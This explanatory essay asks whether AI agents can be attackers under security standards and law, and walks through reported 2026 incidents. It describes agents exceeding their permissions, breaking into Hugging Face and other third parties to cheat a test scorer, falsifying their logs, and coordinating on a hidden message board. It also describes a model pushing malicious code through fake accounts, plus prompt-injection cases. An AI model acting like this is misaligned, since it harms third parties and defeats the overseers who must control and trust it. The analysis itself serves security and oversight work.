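# Can an AI system itself be the attacker under security law and standards?

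## What counts as an attacker, and what an AI agent is permitted to do

Security standards set out how organisations should defend their systems, and computer misuse statutes punish people who enter or damage a system without authorisation. The people who wrote these rules had a human attacker in mind, usually an outsider breaking in. The rules are poorly suited to AI agents, which are AI models that can carry out tasks on computers, because agents can do damage that no human asked for. This became a practical problem in July 2026, when agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that across dozens of AI breaches, agents improvised ways to pursue objectives that humans had set.

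### How an agent comes to hold the keys

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. Agents are built around a large language model, which on its own only produces text. Software called a harness turns some of that text into commands, runs them in a browser, a command line or a mail account, and feeds the results back to the model. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or reaches a limit. Coding assistants and web-browsing agents both work roughly this way.

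Most useful commands need credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that a computer accepts as proof that the holder is allowed access. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how agents usually get theirs. Many people simply give the agent their own password. Programmers often supply an API key, a string of characters that lets other software use a service. The key may stay valid for a long time and give access to the whole service, even though the task needs only a small part of it. In other cases, an administrator assigns the agent a broad role, or someone runs it on a laptop under their own account, so it can do everything that person can.

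All of this is quick to set up, but when a log shows that an employee's account deleted a file, it is no longer clear whether the employee or an agent deleted it. NIST wants each agent to have its own identity and credentials, tied to the identity of the person or system operating it.

Convenience also tends to make an agent's access too broad. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, mentions a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Neither has done anything wrong yet, but both can do much more than their jobs require.

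### Permission, authorisation and intent

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Emily, who asks her agent to look through her work email and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list of suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of messages. Emily checks and finds that the deleted messages were promotions and that she has lost nothing important. She still has reason to object, because she had asked only for suggestions.

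Permission is what a computer system lets an account or program do. The mail server accepted the delete command, so the agent had permission. Authorisation is the right to do something, and Emily had authorised the agent to read and recommend, but not to delete. Intent is what she wanted, which was to see a list.

Authorisation and intent lead to the same conclusion in Emily's case, but they can lead to different ones. Suppose her employer requires staff to keep all client correspondence, and Emily tells the agent to empty an old client folder. The server permits the deletion and Emily intends it, but she has no right to order it. Authorisation has to come from a source with standing to grant it, which may be a system's owner, a contract, a standard or a statute, whereas permission depends only on how someone configured the machine.

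The permission-intent gap is the set of actions that an agent's permissions allow, minus the set that its operator intended. (The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and grants its permissions.) If $P$ is the set of permitted actions and $I$ the set of intended ones, the gap is

$$P \setminus I = \{x : x \in P \text{ and } x \notin I\}.$$

For Emily, $P$ might contain reading, listing, archiving, deleting and sending, while $I$ contains only reading and listing. The gap is then archiving, deleting and sending, and her agent did two of the three. The gap existed before the agent acted, and Emily could have closed most of it by granting read-only access. An agent that steals a password or exploits a flaw to get past a control has gone beyond $P$, so the gap does not cover that conduct.

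The Australian Signals Directorate gives an example of the same pattern with more at stake than promotional email. An organisation tells an agent to maximise a system's uptime, and the agent disables security updates because they force reboots. Every command is within the agent's permissions, no outsider interferes, and the agent meets its operator's target. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of an objective in a way that defeats its purpose.

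Writing down $I$ is much harder than writing down $P$, which is tedious but possible. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes that whoever starts a session declare the task in advance, including the resources and types of action it requires and any explicit prohibitions. The system checks that the declared set lies inside the permitted one, and every action must then satisfy both. That helps, but a declaration only approximates what the person wanted, and people leave things out.

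*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) goes further and argues that no gate can verify intent. A gate can confirm that a purchase is under budget or that a file is on the approved list, but it can only estimate whether the action matches what the user meant. The paper recommends that systems label this judgment as an estimate. It bases part of its argument on Rice's theorem, which rules out any general procedure for deciding what programs will do. Particular, tightly restricted programs can still be verified, so the theorem supports the argument less than the simpler observation that instructions in ordinary language are incomplete.

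For a company's agent, $I$ has to mean the company's intent, not the user's. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) builds its trusted specification from the organisation's policies, the agent's assigned role and its configuration, and deliberately leaves out the user's wishes. Leaving them out seems odd for Emily, who is both user and operator, but it makes sense for a customer service agent. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) points out that such an agent serves many people with conflicting aims, and that a user who could set its permissions could turn it against everyone else.

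$I$ can also change over time. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) observes that a grant of authority can become inappropriate even when nothing about the agent has changed. Practitioners also seem to see a difference between what an agent may do and what the user asked for. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software workers, recommends that permission systems separate the two.

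Zhang and colleagues tested how often agents take actions that are technically possible but not covered by their instructions. They collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and built 286 test tasks from them, each with a list of such actions. They ran four models in three harnesses at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 6,864 runs. In 19.2% of runs, the agent took at least one action on the list. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model and harness to 26.6% for the worst. In one run, the user asked for a quarterly target figure from the agent's workspace, and the agent searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file.

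More reasoning barely changed how often agents overstepped (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't, though this correlation doesn't show that consulting caused the difference.

The 19.2% is a poor guide to everyday use. The researchers built the tasks around known failures and put some pressure to overstep into each one, so the rate on routine work could be much lower. But they counted only the actions they had listed beforehand and would have missed any others. The experiment does show that current models do not reliably keep to an instruction when the software lets them exceed it.

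### Four roles for AI in an attack

People use "AI attack" for several quite different things, and most of them involve a human attacker of the familiar sort.

- AI can be a tool. A criminal uses a model to find software flaws or write convincing fraudulent emails, and the harm is the criminal's purpose from start to finish.
- AI can be the target. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, note that the weights of a leading model, the numbers that training produces, represent billions of dollars of research and attract the intelligence services of other states.
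- AI can be a hijacked go-between. In prompt injection, an outsider plants text that redirects an agent. The Frontier Model Forum gives the case of an email with hidden instructions that make the recipient's agent collect sensitive messages and forward them to the sender. OWASP (2025), a software security organisation, cites an incident known as EchoLeak among those in which hidden prompts turned workplace assistants into channels for leaking data.
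- AI can be the source of the harmful conduct. Nobody planted an instruction and nobody wanted the harm. The agent arrived at it while pursuing a task, as the uptime agent did.

An AI system can be the tool, target, go-between or source in an attack, and whether it can be the attacker is a question about the last of these roles. In the other three, investigators can look for a person who meant to do harm. When the AI system is the source, the usual explanation is misalignment, which means that the model pursues ends or uses methods that its developer (the organisation that trained it) or operator did not intend. A model can be misaligned without being malicious or conscious.

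It can be difficult in practice to tell whether an agent is the source of an attack or a go-between. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent with broad write access that installs security patches. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone with little power has used the power of a trusted system. An agent that deleted the same logs unprompted, to free disk space, would leave much the same trace on the disk, though no malicious request would have come before the deletion.

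The source role is important in its own right. Zhang and colleagues compared 87 matched pairs of tasks, one version with a malicious injection and the other with an ordinary pressure from normal work. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with the injection and 23.5% with the ordinary pressure. Some of the difference may arise because developers train models to resist injected instructions, and the test used a limited range of injections. Still, a security plan that covers only injections would miss many of the failures in that experiment.

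Gekker and colleagues recommend that organisations plan for AI systems attacking the infrastructure that hosts them, but they define this scenario as one in which an attacker, either a human or another AI, directs the system. They add in a note that most of the same work would also help if a model began to behave as an attacker with nobody directing it.

### Three questions inside one

"Can an AI system be the attacker?" combines three questions. The first is whether the agent is a threat actor, meaning a possible source of deliberate harm that a security plan should prepare for. The second is whether it can be an offender, meaning something that can commit a crime. The third is who is responsible, meaning who must answer for the damage or pay for it.

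An incident in Australia in August 2026 shows how widely answers about what an AI agent is permitted to do can differ. A man identified only as Andrew told ABC News that he had asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, to book his gym classes and then to move him up a waiting list. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* recounts that the agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It removed the person in first place, moving Andrew from fourth to third, and could not put the person back when he asked. The gym's software had permitted the cancellation, but it is hard to believe that the gym had authorised it, and Andrew had not asked the agent to remove anyone. The story rests largely on his own account, and some readers doubted it because he works for a company that sells AI products.

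If the account is accurate, the agent is a threat to plan for. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded within a day by telling providers of online services to consider that agents might find and exploit vulnerabilities at speed and scale. An organisation would record that threat in its threat model, a written account of what it is protecting, from whom, and what it assumes they can do. A company running its own agent might also list the agent as an insider, meaning someone who could use their authorised access to do harm. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a new insider risk* reduces insider risk to authorised access and damaging action, whether careless or deliberate, so the label does not require intent.

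An AI agent cannot be liable as an offender, according to the technology lawyer Hayden Delaney, because only a legal person can be liable. "Software is not a legal person," he told ABC News, in a remark that The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* repeats. For most serious crimes, a prosecutor must also prove a mental element, or mens rea, meaning intent, knowledge or recklessness.

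Some theorists define intention in a way that could cover software. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) counts an outcome as intended if another action would have served the agent equally well, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. This includes outcomes that are steps towards a goal. By that test, the gym agent may well have intended to remove the stranger, since the removal was how Andrew moved up, but a court still could not put the agent on trial.

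Nobody has settled who is responsible. The Next Web's candidates are Andrew, the developers of OpenClaw, the company that supplied the model, and the gym that left its system open. The creator of OpenClaw told Information Age that no one had specified the exact model involved.

Different professions need different parts of the answer. A security officer has to decide whether to include the agent in the threat model, which requires no view on criminal law. Prosecutors and defence lawyers need to know whether any human had the required state of mind, while lawyers in a civil claim look for someone who owed a duty and could have prevented the loss. An insurer must work out whether the event was an attack, a malfunction or a customer's own mistake, because a policy may cover one and exclude another. Regulators have to decide whether it belongs in the same reports as a break-in by a human. Legislators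 face the broadest choice. If a statute punishes only people, there may be no offender when an agent harms someone, but if it automatically blames the operator, someone like Andrew can be punished for asking to move up a waiting list.

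## Establishing what the agent did and whose permission it had

Security officers, prosecutors and insurers want different things from an investigation, but they all need the same facts first. Suppose a company runs a maintenance agent with write access to 40 code repositories (stores of source code and its history) and their backups. An engineer asks the agent to update one repository by six o'clock. Storage is nearly full, so the agent deletes the backups of several other repositories to make room and finishes on time. The next morning, somebody notices that the backups are gone.

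An investigator has five questions to ask, in this order:

1. Which account acted?
2. Who granted that account its permissions?
3. Whose system did it reach?
4. What instructions did the agent have?
5. Did an outsider redirect it?

The agent's account, permissions and ownership come first because investigators can usually establish them from records that the agent didn't write. The agent's instructions and any redirection need more interpretation, and that work is wasted if investigators have the wrong agent.

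### What the records can establish

The storage system's log will show which account deleted the backups, and when, but it is reliable only if the agent can't alter it. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, studied the Hugging Face intrusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), using about 1,300 transcripts of agents' commands, the results and the agents' reasoning. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified entries to show a different command from the one they had run. The examples METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' environments had reset. Logs on the receiving system are safer, at least until the agent gains administrator rights there.

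To establish permission, investigators check the access settings and who issued the credential. If they can recover the settings as they stood at the time, these are good evidence of what the system would allow, but weaker evidence of what anyone had authorised. In the maintenance case, an administrator may have opened all 40 repositories to the agent because that was quicker than adding them one at a time. The agents that entered Hugging Face started with real users' credentials, which they had found on the public internet. The servers accepted those credentials, but that doesn't show that the users had agreed to let the agents use them.

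Ownership is simple in the maintenance case, because everything belongs to the company, but it is harder to establish when one firm's software runs on another firm's machines. During the Hugging Face intrusion, agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI writes that Modal confirmed its own platform had remained secure. The agents had entered the customer's system, so they needed the customer's authorisation, which they lacked. An investigator with only the network address would have taken the system to be Modal's.

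Instructions include the user's request, the operator's standing rules and any messages from other agents. A saved prompt is reliable evidence of what the instructions said, but it often leaves their limits unclear. For instance, the engineer said nothing about backups. The prompt in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was more explicit, naming the networks that agents could attack and several systems that they could not. But according to OpenAI (2026), whose model took part, nobody had told the agents how they could use the live internet access that AISI gave them. Breaking a stated limit is much stronger evidence of misalignment than doing something nobody thought to mention.

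To find out whether an outsider redirected the agent, investigators need a complete record of what it read before its behavior changed, including web pages, emails, files and the output of other programs. That record can reveal a prompt injection, but investigators can't rule one out if part of the record is missing.

Another record is the model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, which it generates while working out what to do next. The maintenance agent might have written that old backups were safe to remove. This appears to be the only record that gives a reason. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, notes that Anthropic's research found such reasoning is often inaccurate, while follow-up work by METR suggests it may still be highly informative. Investigators should treat it as a lead and check it against what the agent did.

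### The four cases

With those answers, an investigator can sort the agent's conduct into one of four cases.

1. The agent acts within its permissions but against its operator's intent. The maintenance agent belongs here.
2. The agent goes beyond its permissions on its operator's own systems, for instance by obtaining administrator rights that nobody gave it.
3. The agent enters a third party's system.
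4. The agent has a user's permission but acts against the wishes of a site's owner, as when Perplexity's Comet assistant shops on Amazon for a customer although Amazon objects.

Investigators can sort a hijacked agent's conduct in the same way, by what it reached.

A single incident can fall under several cases, so it helps to classify each action separately. The Australian gym agent had Andrew's permission to use the booking site for him, which suggests case 4. But it also cancelled a stranger's place, which Andrew had no right to allow, so that act fits case 3 better.

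### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion grew out of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test with its usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off, in environments meant to isolate agents from the internet and from each other. Agents could still install software from Artifactory, an internal package store, using a single credential that OpenAI had given to many of them.

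In May, during earlier training runs, agents began leaving each other notes in Artifactory, using the shared credential and, OpenAI reports, without exploiting any flaw. This was case 1, since OpenAI had meant the credential for installing packages. On June 26, agents gained administrator rights to Artifactory, which was case 2. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. By July 4 the agents were generating so much traffic that Artifactory failed. OpenAI then found the break-in, took Artifactory offline, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

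The next day, an agent set up a new message board in the replacement store. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used it up to July 13 and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It also estimates that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Earlier accounts had described one or two agents. OpenAI said METR's figure was accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

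Case 3 was the entry into Hugging Face. By OpenAI's account, agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's live service. They also downloaded four private code repositories, gained administrator access to a computing cluster and copied some private data. They stored files in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI dates the compromise to July 11–13. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports that Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13. The dates probably differ because the two companies count different things as the start.

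When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, it did not know who was responsible and had already reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 20, while investigating an alert on its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. It had also found OpenAI's Artifactory address and the same Organization 1 account in its own investigation. No one could say whose agents they were until records from both companies were compared. OpenAI went public on July 21, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

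On July 19, an alert about OpenAI's own research systems led the company to the answer. Agents had taken full control of one machine and moved on to others connected to it. In a separate run that day, agents using a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind. They used the keys to regain administrator rights over Artifactory, then gained the same rights over a computing cluster. With credentials they obtained there, they set up public entry points that could have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to internet traffic. All of this was case 2, and OpenAI's technical report treats it as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face compromise.

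The agents' instructions make an innocent misunderstanding unlikely. Each agent was told to attack an assigned program through one specified flaw and was told that other approaches would fail. METR quotes one agent that wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The task may well have been impossible, since OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR describes one agent that refused to take part because the activity was malicious, but it found none that tried to alert a human.

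Their motive is less certain. METR had AI agents label the motives of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, the program that would grade their work, and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. METR concluded that the main aim was to learn how to fool the scorer, whereas OpenAI's report describes the agents as looking for solutions. On either account they were trying to cheat on a test, and Hugging Face's data was useful to them only for that. The attack was unnecessary, because they had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of setting up the board. They believed that the scorer would check how they got the answers, but OpenAI had not set up any such check.

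METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI set the scope of the work, supplied the data and could redact non-public information. Because there were so many long transcripts, the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR noticed that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and could not rule out that Sol had misled the investigators. The finding that many agents knew they were out of scope is fairly secure, because METR quotes several of them directly. The breakdown of motives is less certain, because the investigators had no time to check the labels in detail.

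### Using replays to test an explanation

In other incidents in 2026, models wrote that their target was only a simulation. If they believed it, the damage looks more like a mistake. Researchers can test for that belief by restarting the model from some point in the transcript, changing the evidence and seeing whether it acts differently. A model that attacks only because it thinks the target is fake should stop once it learns that the target is real.

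Anthropic disclosed on July 30, 2026 that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, adds a fourth incident, from January. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts, missing a set that included the January incident, and later widened the search to about 481 million. In each incident, the prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts listed the systems in scope. All four incidents fall under case 3.

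| Model | What it reached | What it concluded about the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed a malicious package it had published, and a security vendor's database | Repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A company whose name resembled that of the fictional target; it downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised a real company but assumed that it was in scope |
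| Internal research model | Accounts of unrelated third parties | Decided that it was on a replica of the internet, then realised its error and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Systems of third parties | Not yet analysed in depth; it broke in after it was unable to abort its task |

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It withdrew that reading in September and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

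The models behaved differently in the replays. Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so a mistaken belief about authorisation explains a good deal of what it did. When Mythos 5 was given clearer signs that the environment was real, it became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but attacked at much the same rate, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A mistaken belief that it was in a simulation therefore explains much less of its behaviour. The internal research model had stopped of its own accord in the real incident but carried on in most replays, so it may have stopped by luck.

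AISI's test gave similar results. It began on July 25, 2026 with internet access deliberately on and cybersecurity safeguards off. AISI ran the challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the activity within about an hour. No real-world harm followed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, about one in five.

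In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) described AISI's replays of the scenario. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

The evidence best supports a model that was trying to finish its task and gave too little weight to who might get hurt. It doesn't show that Mythos 5 intended to hurt anyone. In the four incidents that Anthropic reported in September, the models pursued no goal beyond the exercises they had been given, and in some cases they tried to stop. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to recklessness combined with biased reasoning. However, the replays are simulations, and a model may behave differently if it notices that. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's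 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less in the replays and that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The cause could be better training, or the newer models could be realising more often that they are being tested.

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, complains in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people have lumped these incidents together. OpenAI's agents found their own way out of containment, earlier tests by Anthropic and Meta were online by accident, and AISI gave its agents internet access deliberately. In every case, Martin says, nobody was monitoring the agents. The differences matter for establishing permission, because AISI's agents were allowed to use the internet, OpenAI's were not, and Anthropic's had permission only by mistake. But permission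 to use the internet did not settle whether any of the agents could enter someone else's system, because only the owner of that system could authorise that.

### How the classification goes wrong

Investigators can mistake a hijacked agent for a misaligned one. Suppose an outsider had planted a note in one of the 40 repositories telling maintenance tools to clear old backups. The storage log alone wouldn't reveal the note. Investigators could catch the mistake by reviewing what the agent had read and finding an instruction that came from neither the engineer nor the company, especially if the agent changed course right after reading it. They can then replay the task without the note. They need to do this more than once, because the same model can act differently from one run to the next, as Anthropic's internal research model did. If the agent leaves the backups alone across these replays,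 the note was probably the cause.

The reverse mistake is also possible. About a quarter of the 100 attackers in METR's sample were following an assignment from another agent or a division of labour among agents. Somebody who read only one of those transcripts could easily conclude that an outsider had hijacked the agent, but the assignments came from other agents that OpenAI was running. METR could see this because it had both the message board and the transcripts and could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it.

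A shared account causes a different kind of error because it hides which agent acted. If the company's maintenance and testing agents use the same login, the log can't show which one deleted the backups, and the company may restrict the wrong one. Timing usually reveals a shared account, which may be active in two places at once or doing work that belongs to two unrelated tasks. Investigators can then match each log entry to a command in a particular agent's transcript. METR did this with a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that the agents in its dataset had produced well over 95% of the relevant traffic on the board.

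One company's agent can use credentials from another company's agent. In AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another lab's agent had left in public view. Anyone who identified the agent by the token alone would have blamed the wrong developer's model. Names can also mislead investigators. The Hugging Face attackers chose their own names on the message board, and on July 13 one admitted that it had posted as another by mistake and set off an action it hadn't intended.

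Investigators can also mistake an ordinary fault for a deliberate act. For example, a scheduled clean-up with the wrong date can delete backups. If that happened, the deletions will follow the clean-up's schedule, probably including some from hours when the agent was idle, and the agent's transcript will contain no matching command. If the agent's own commands deleted the backups, a fault elsewhere may explain how it was able to delete them, but not why it did.

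Both elements were present in a test by Irregular, a security firm that evaluates models for OpenAI. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain, and a model broke into the real website. OpenAI says the model mistook the site for part of the exercise. The shared name makes that plausible and explains why the model attacked this site rather than another. But Anthropic accepted much the same explanation for its own models in July and had to withdraw it after running replays. OpenAI reported no replays in its August 4 account of the incident, so it remains possible that the model would have attacked the site even if it had known the site was real.

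## Checking the agent against the attackers that security standards describe

Security officers usually take their definitions from published standards, which differ on whether software can be an attacker. Some definitions require the attacker to be human, others require malice or a lack of authorisation, and a few require none of these. The same incident can therefore be an attack under one standard and a malfunction under another.

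### What counts as an attack

NIST's online glossary gives four definitions of *attack* from different NIST publications. The one that appears in the most publications covers "any kind of malicious activity" aimed at collecting, disrupting, denying, degrading or destroying information or a system's resources. It doesn't mention people, so activity by software could qualify, but only if it is malicious. Nothing suggests that the maintenance agent was trying to hurt anyone, so case 1 falls outside the definition.

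Cases 2 and 3 are harder because "malicious" describes the activity here, not the actor. Breaking into another company's servers to cheat on a test looks malicious from the outside, whatever the model's reasons. One of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face for that reason. But an investigator who takes the word to describe motive would probably conclude the opposite, since METR found that the attackers were mostly trying to fool a scorer.

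NIST's guide to securing industrial control systems defines an attack as an attempt to gain "unauthorized access" to a system's services, resources or information, or to compromise its integrity, availability or confidentiality. This clearly covers an agent that takes administrator rights nobody gave it (case 2) or enters a third party's system (case 3). In case 1 the agent already has access, so only the second half of the definition can apply. The maintenance agent tried to delete the backups, and deleting them made them unavailable, but it is debatable whether that was an attempt to compromise availability. In case 4, Comet has the customer's permission but Amazon objects, so the answer depends on which of them can authorise access.

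The widest definition comes from NIST's guide to active content, which is software that can act without a user's explicit intervention, according to NICCS's *Explore Terms*, a US government glossary. The guide defines an attack as any threat that materialises and affects the confidentiality, integrity, accountability or availability of a computing resource. The definition doesn't mention an actor, a motive or authorisation, so any of the four cases qualifies if it does that sort of damage. A power cut also qualifies, so the definition gives a security officer no reason to plan for an agent differently from a power cut.

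The glossary's remaining definition requires a purpose, such as disabling a computing environment or stealing controlled information. The agents that entered Hugging Face copied private data on purpose, but only to cheat.

Outside the United States, many organisations follow the ISO/IEC 27000 family of standards. SNIA's *attack*, a dictionary entry from a data storage industry association, reproduces the 2018 edition's definition of an attack as an "attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable, steal" an asset, or to gain unauthorised access to it or make unauthorised use of it. IADC Lexicon's *Attack* gives the same wording from the 2009 edition. The definition doesn't mention who or what carries out the attack, and the word "unauthorized" applies only to access and use. Under a literal reading, the maintenance agent's deletion is an attack because the agent attempted to destroy an asset,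 but an archivist's deletion of files that the company no longer needs is also an attack. Nobody reads the standard that way, which suggests that readers assume destruction must also be unauthorised to count as an attack. Under that assumption, case 1 again depends on whether permission to write to a backup store includes the right to empty it.

Several US definitions also require intention. Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, lists one in which a cyber attack is an "intentional act" of trying to bypass a security control. NICCS attributes an "active attack" to an "intentional threat source". Neither definition requires the source to be human. The theory of intention described earlier would count an agent as acting intentionally if it bypasses a control because that helps it reach its goal. Anyone who thinks only conscious beings have intentions would exclude the agent, and the glossaries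 don't settle which view applies.

### What counts as an attacker

Agents fit definitions of the attacker less easily. *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes an attacker as "a party who acts with malicious intent" to compromise an information system. NIST's entry for *adversary* begins with a "person, group, organization, or government" that carries out harmful activities or intends to.

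Someone who does harm without intending it still qualifies as an adversary under NIST's definition, because of the "or". An agent doesn't qualify, whatever its state of mind, because it isn't a person or a body made up of people. NIST's most common definition of an attack, by contrast, requires malice but doesn't require a human. An organisation that uses both definitions could therefore suffer an attack that had no adversary.

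The entry also includes a definition from a NIST publication on hash functions, a basic tool of cryptography. It defines an adversary as an "entity" that is not authorised to access or modify information, or that works to defeat the protections on it. An AI agent can be an entity, and the agents that entered Hugging Face met both conditions. However, cryptographers wrote this definition for a narrow purpose, and few security officers are likely to consult it when setting policy on AI agents.

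NIST's *threat actor* entry shows the same split. NIST's guide to sharing threat information defines a threat actor as "an individual or a group posing a threat". Two later publications on business risk use wider wording, "the source of risk" in one and "the instigators of risks" in the other, and an AI agent fits either. The IADC Lexicon, compiled for the drilling industry, also has both kinds of definition under *Threat Agent*. One covers only people, organisations and governments. The other, from a 2017 guide to security in the oil and gas industry, covers the "causative agent of a threat action" without limiting what that agent can be.

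Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, comes closest to naming the AI agent. *Developer intro to CC* (2024), a presentation by the security testing company atsec, reproduces the passage, which lists hackers, malicious users, users who make honest mistakes, "computer processes", and accidents as examples of threat agents. A threat agent may seek to abuse an asset in a way "contrary to the interests of the owner".

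This test differs from authorisation and works better in case 1. The company had an interest in keeping its backups, so the maintenance agent was a threat agent even though its permissions covered every command it ran. Comet would also count, at least from Amazon's side, because Amazon owns the site and objects to Comet's use of it. But the category includes accidents, so an evaluator can infer very little from it about how a threat agent will behave. The examples allow an evaluator to list an AI agent but don't require it. A newer edition has also replaced ISO/IEC (2022), the international version of the same text, so anyone drafting a policy should check the current wording.

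### What a plan loses by treating the agent as a fault

These definitions start to affect spending when an organisation assesses its risks. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, also known as SP 800-30, tells organisations to identify their threat sources, meaning whatever could set off a harmful event. It defines a threat source as either the "intent and method" behind a deliberate exploitation of a weakness, or a "situation and method" that may exploit one by accident. It then sorts threat sources into four types:

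- Adversarial sources are individuals, groups, organisations or states that seek to exploit an organisation's dependence on computers.
- Accidental sources are people who make mistakes in their everyday work.
- Structural sources are failures of equipment, environmental controls or software, caused by ageing, exhausted resources or other conditions outside the expected range.
- Environmental sources are natural disasters and failures of outside infrastructure, such as the power supply.

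An AI agent doesn't fit any of these types well. It isn't one of the listed adversaries, and the accidental type covers only mistakes by individuals. The structural type includes software, so an assessor in a hurry would probably put the agent there, but the agent hasn't worn out or broken down. In the maintenance case, the exhausted resource was the nearly full storage, and the agent deleted other repositories' backups to deal with it.

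The victim of another company's agent can also list that company as the adversary. Hugging Face could try this with OpenAI, whose agents harmed it. However, the guide describes adversarial sources as those that "seek to exploit" their target, and Hugging Face's chief executive said that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

Under the guide, the choice of type determines what an assessor rates and how they estimate likelihood. An assessor rates an adversary on capability, intent and targeting, and uses those ratings to estimate how likely an event is. Every other source is rated only on the range of its effects, meaning how many of the organisation's systems it could affect, and the assessor estimates likelihood from historical evidence and other data. This works for disks, which fail at fairly steady rates, but works badly for an agent, because a company can replace the underlying model overnight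 and past incidents are then poor evidence of what the new one will do. AISI's test did produce a rate for Mythos 5, but it comes from a single scenario with the model's safeguards off.

According to the guide, adversaries respond to defences, while other threats, such as a disk failure, do not. An adversary may change its timing, target, resources or method to get past a safeguard, which the guide calls threat shifting. OpenAI's agents did something close to this when they replaced their lost message board and turned from their assigned target to Hugging Face.

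A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are 50 possible ways around a control, and each has an independent 2% chance of being open. A random fault that strikes one of them gets through 2% of the time. An agent that tries all 50 gets through with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{50} \approx 0.64.$$

Planners who assume that faults are random will badly underestimate anything that keeps searching for weaknesses, even though real weaknesses aren't independent and many agents would give up long before the fiftieth attempt.

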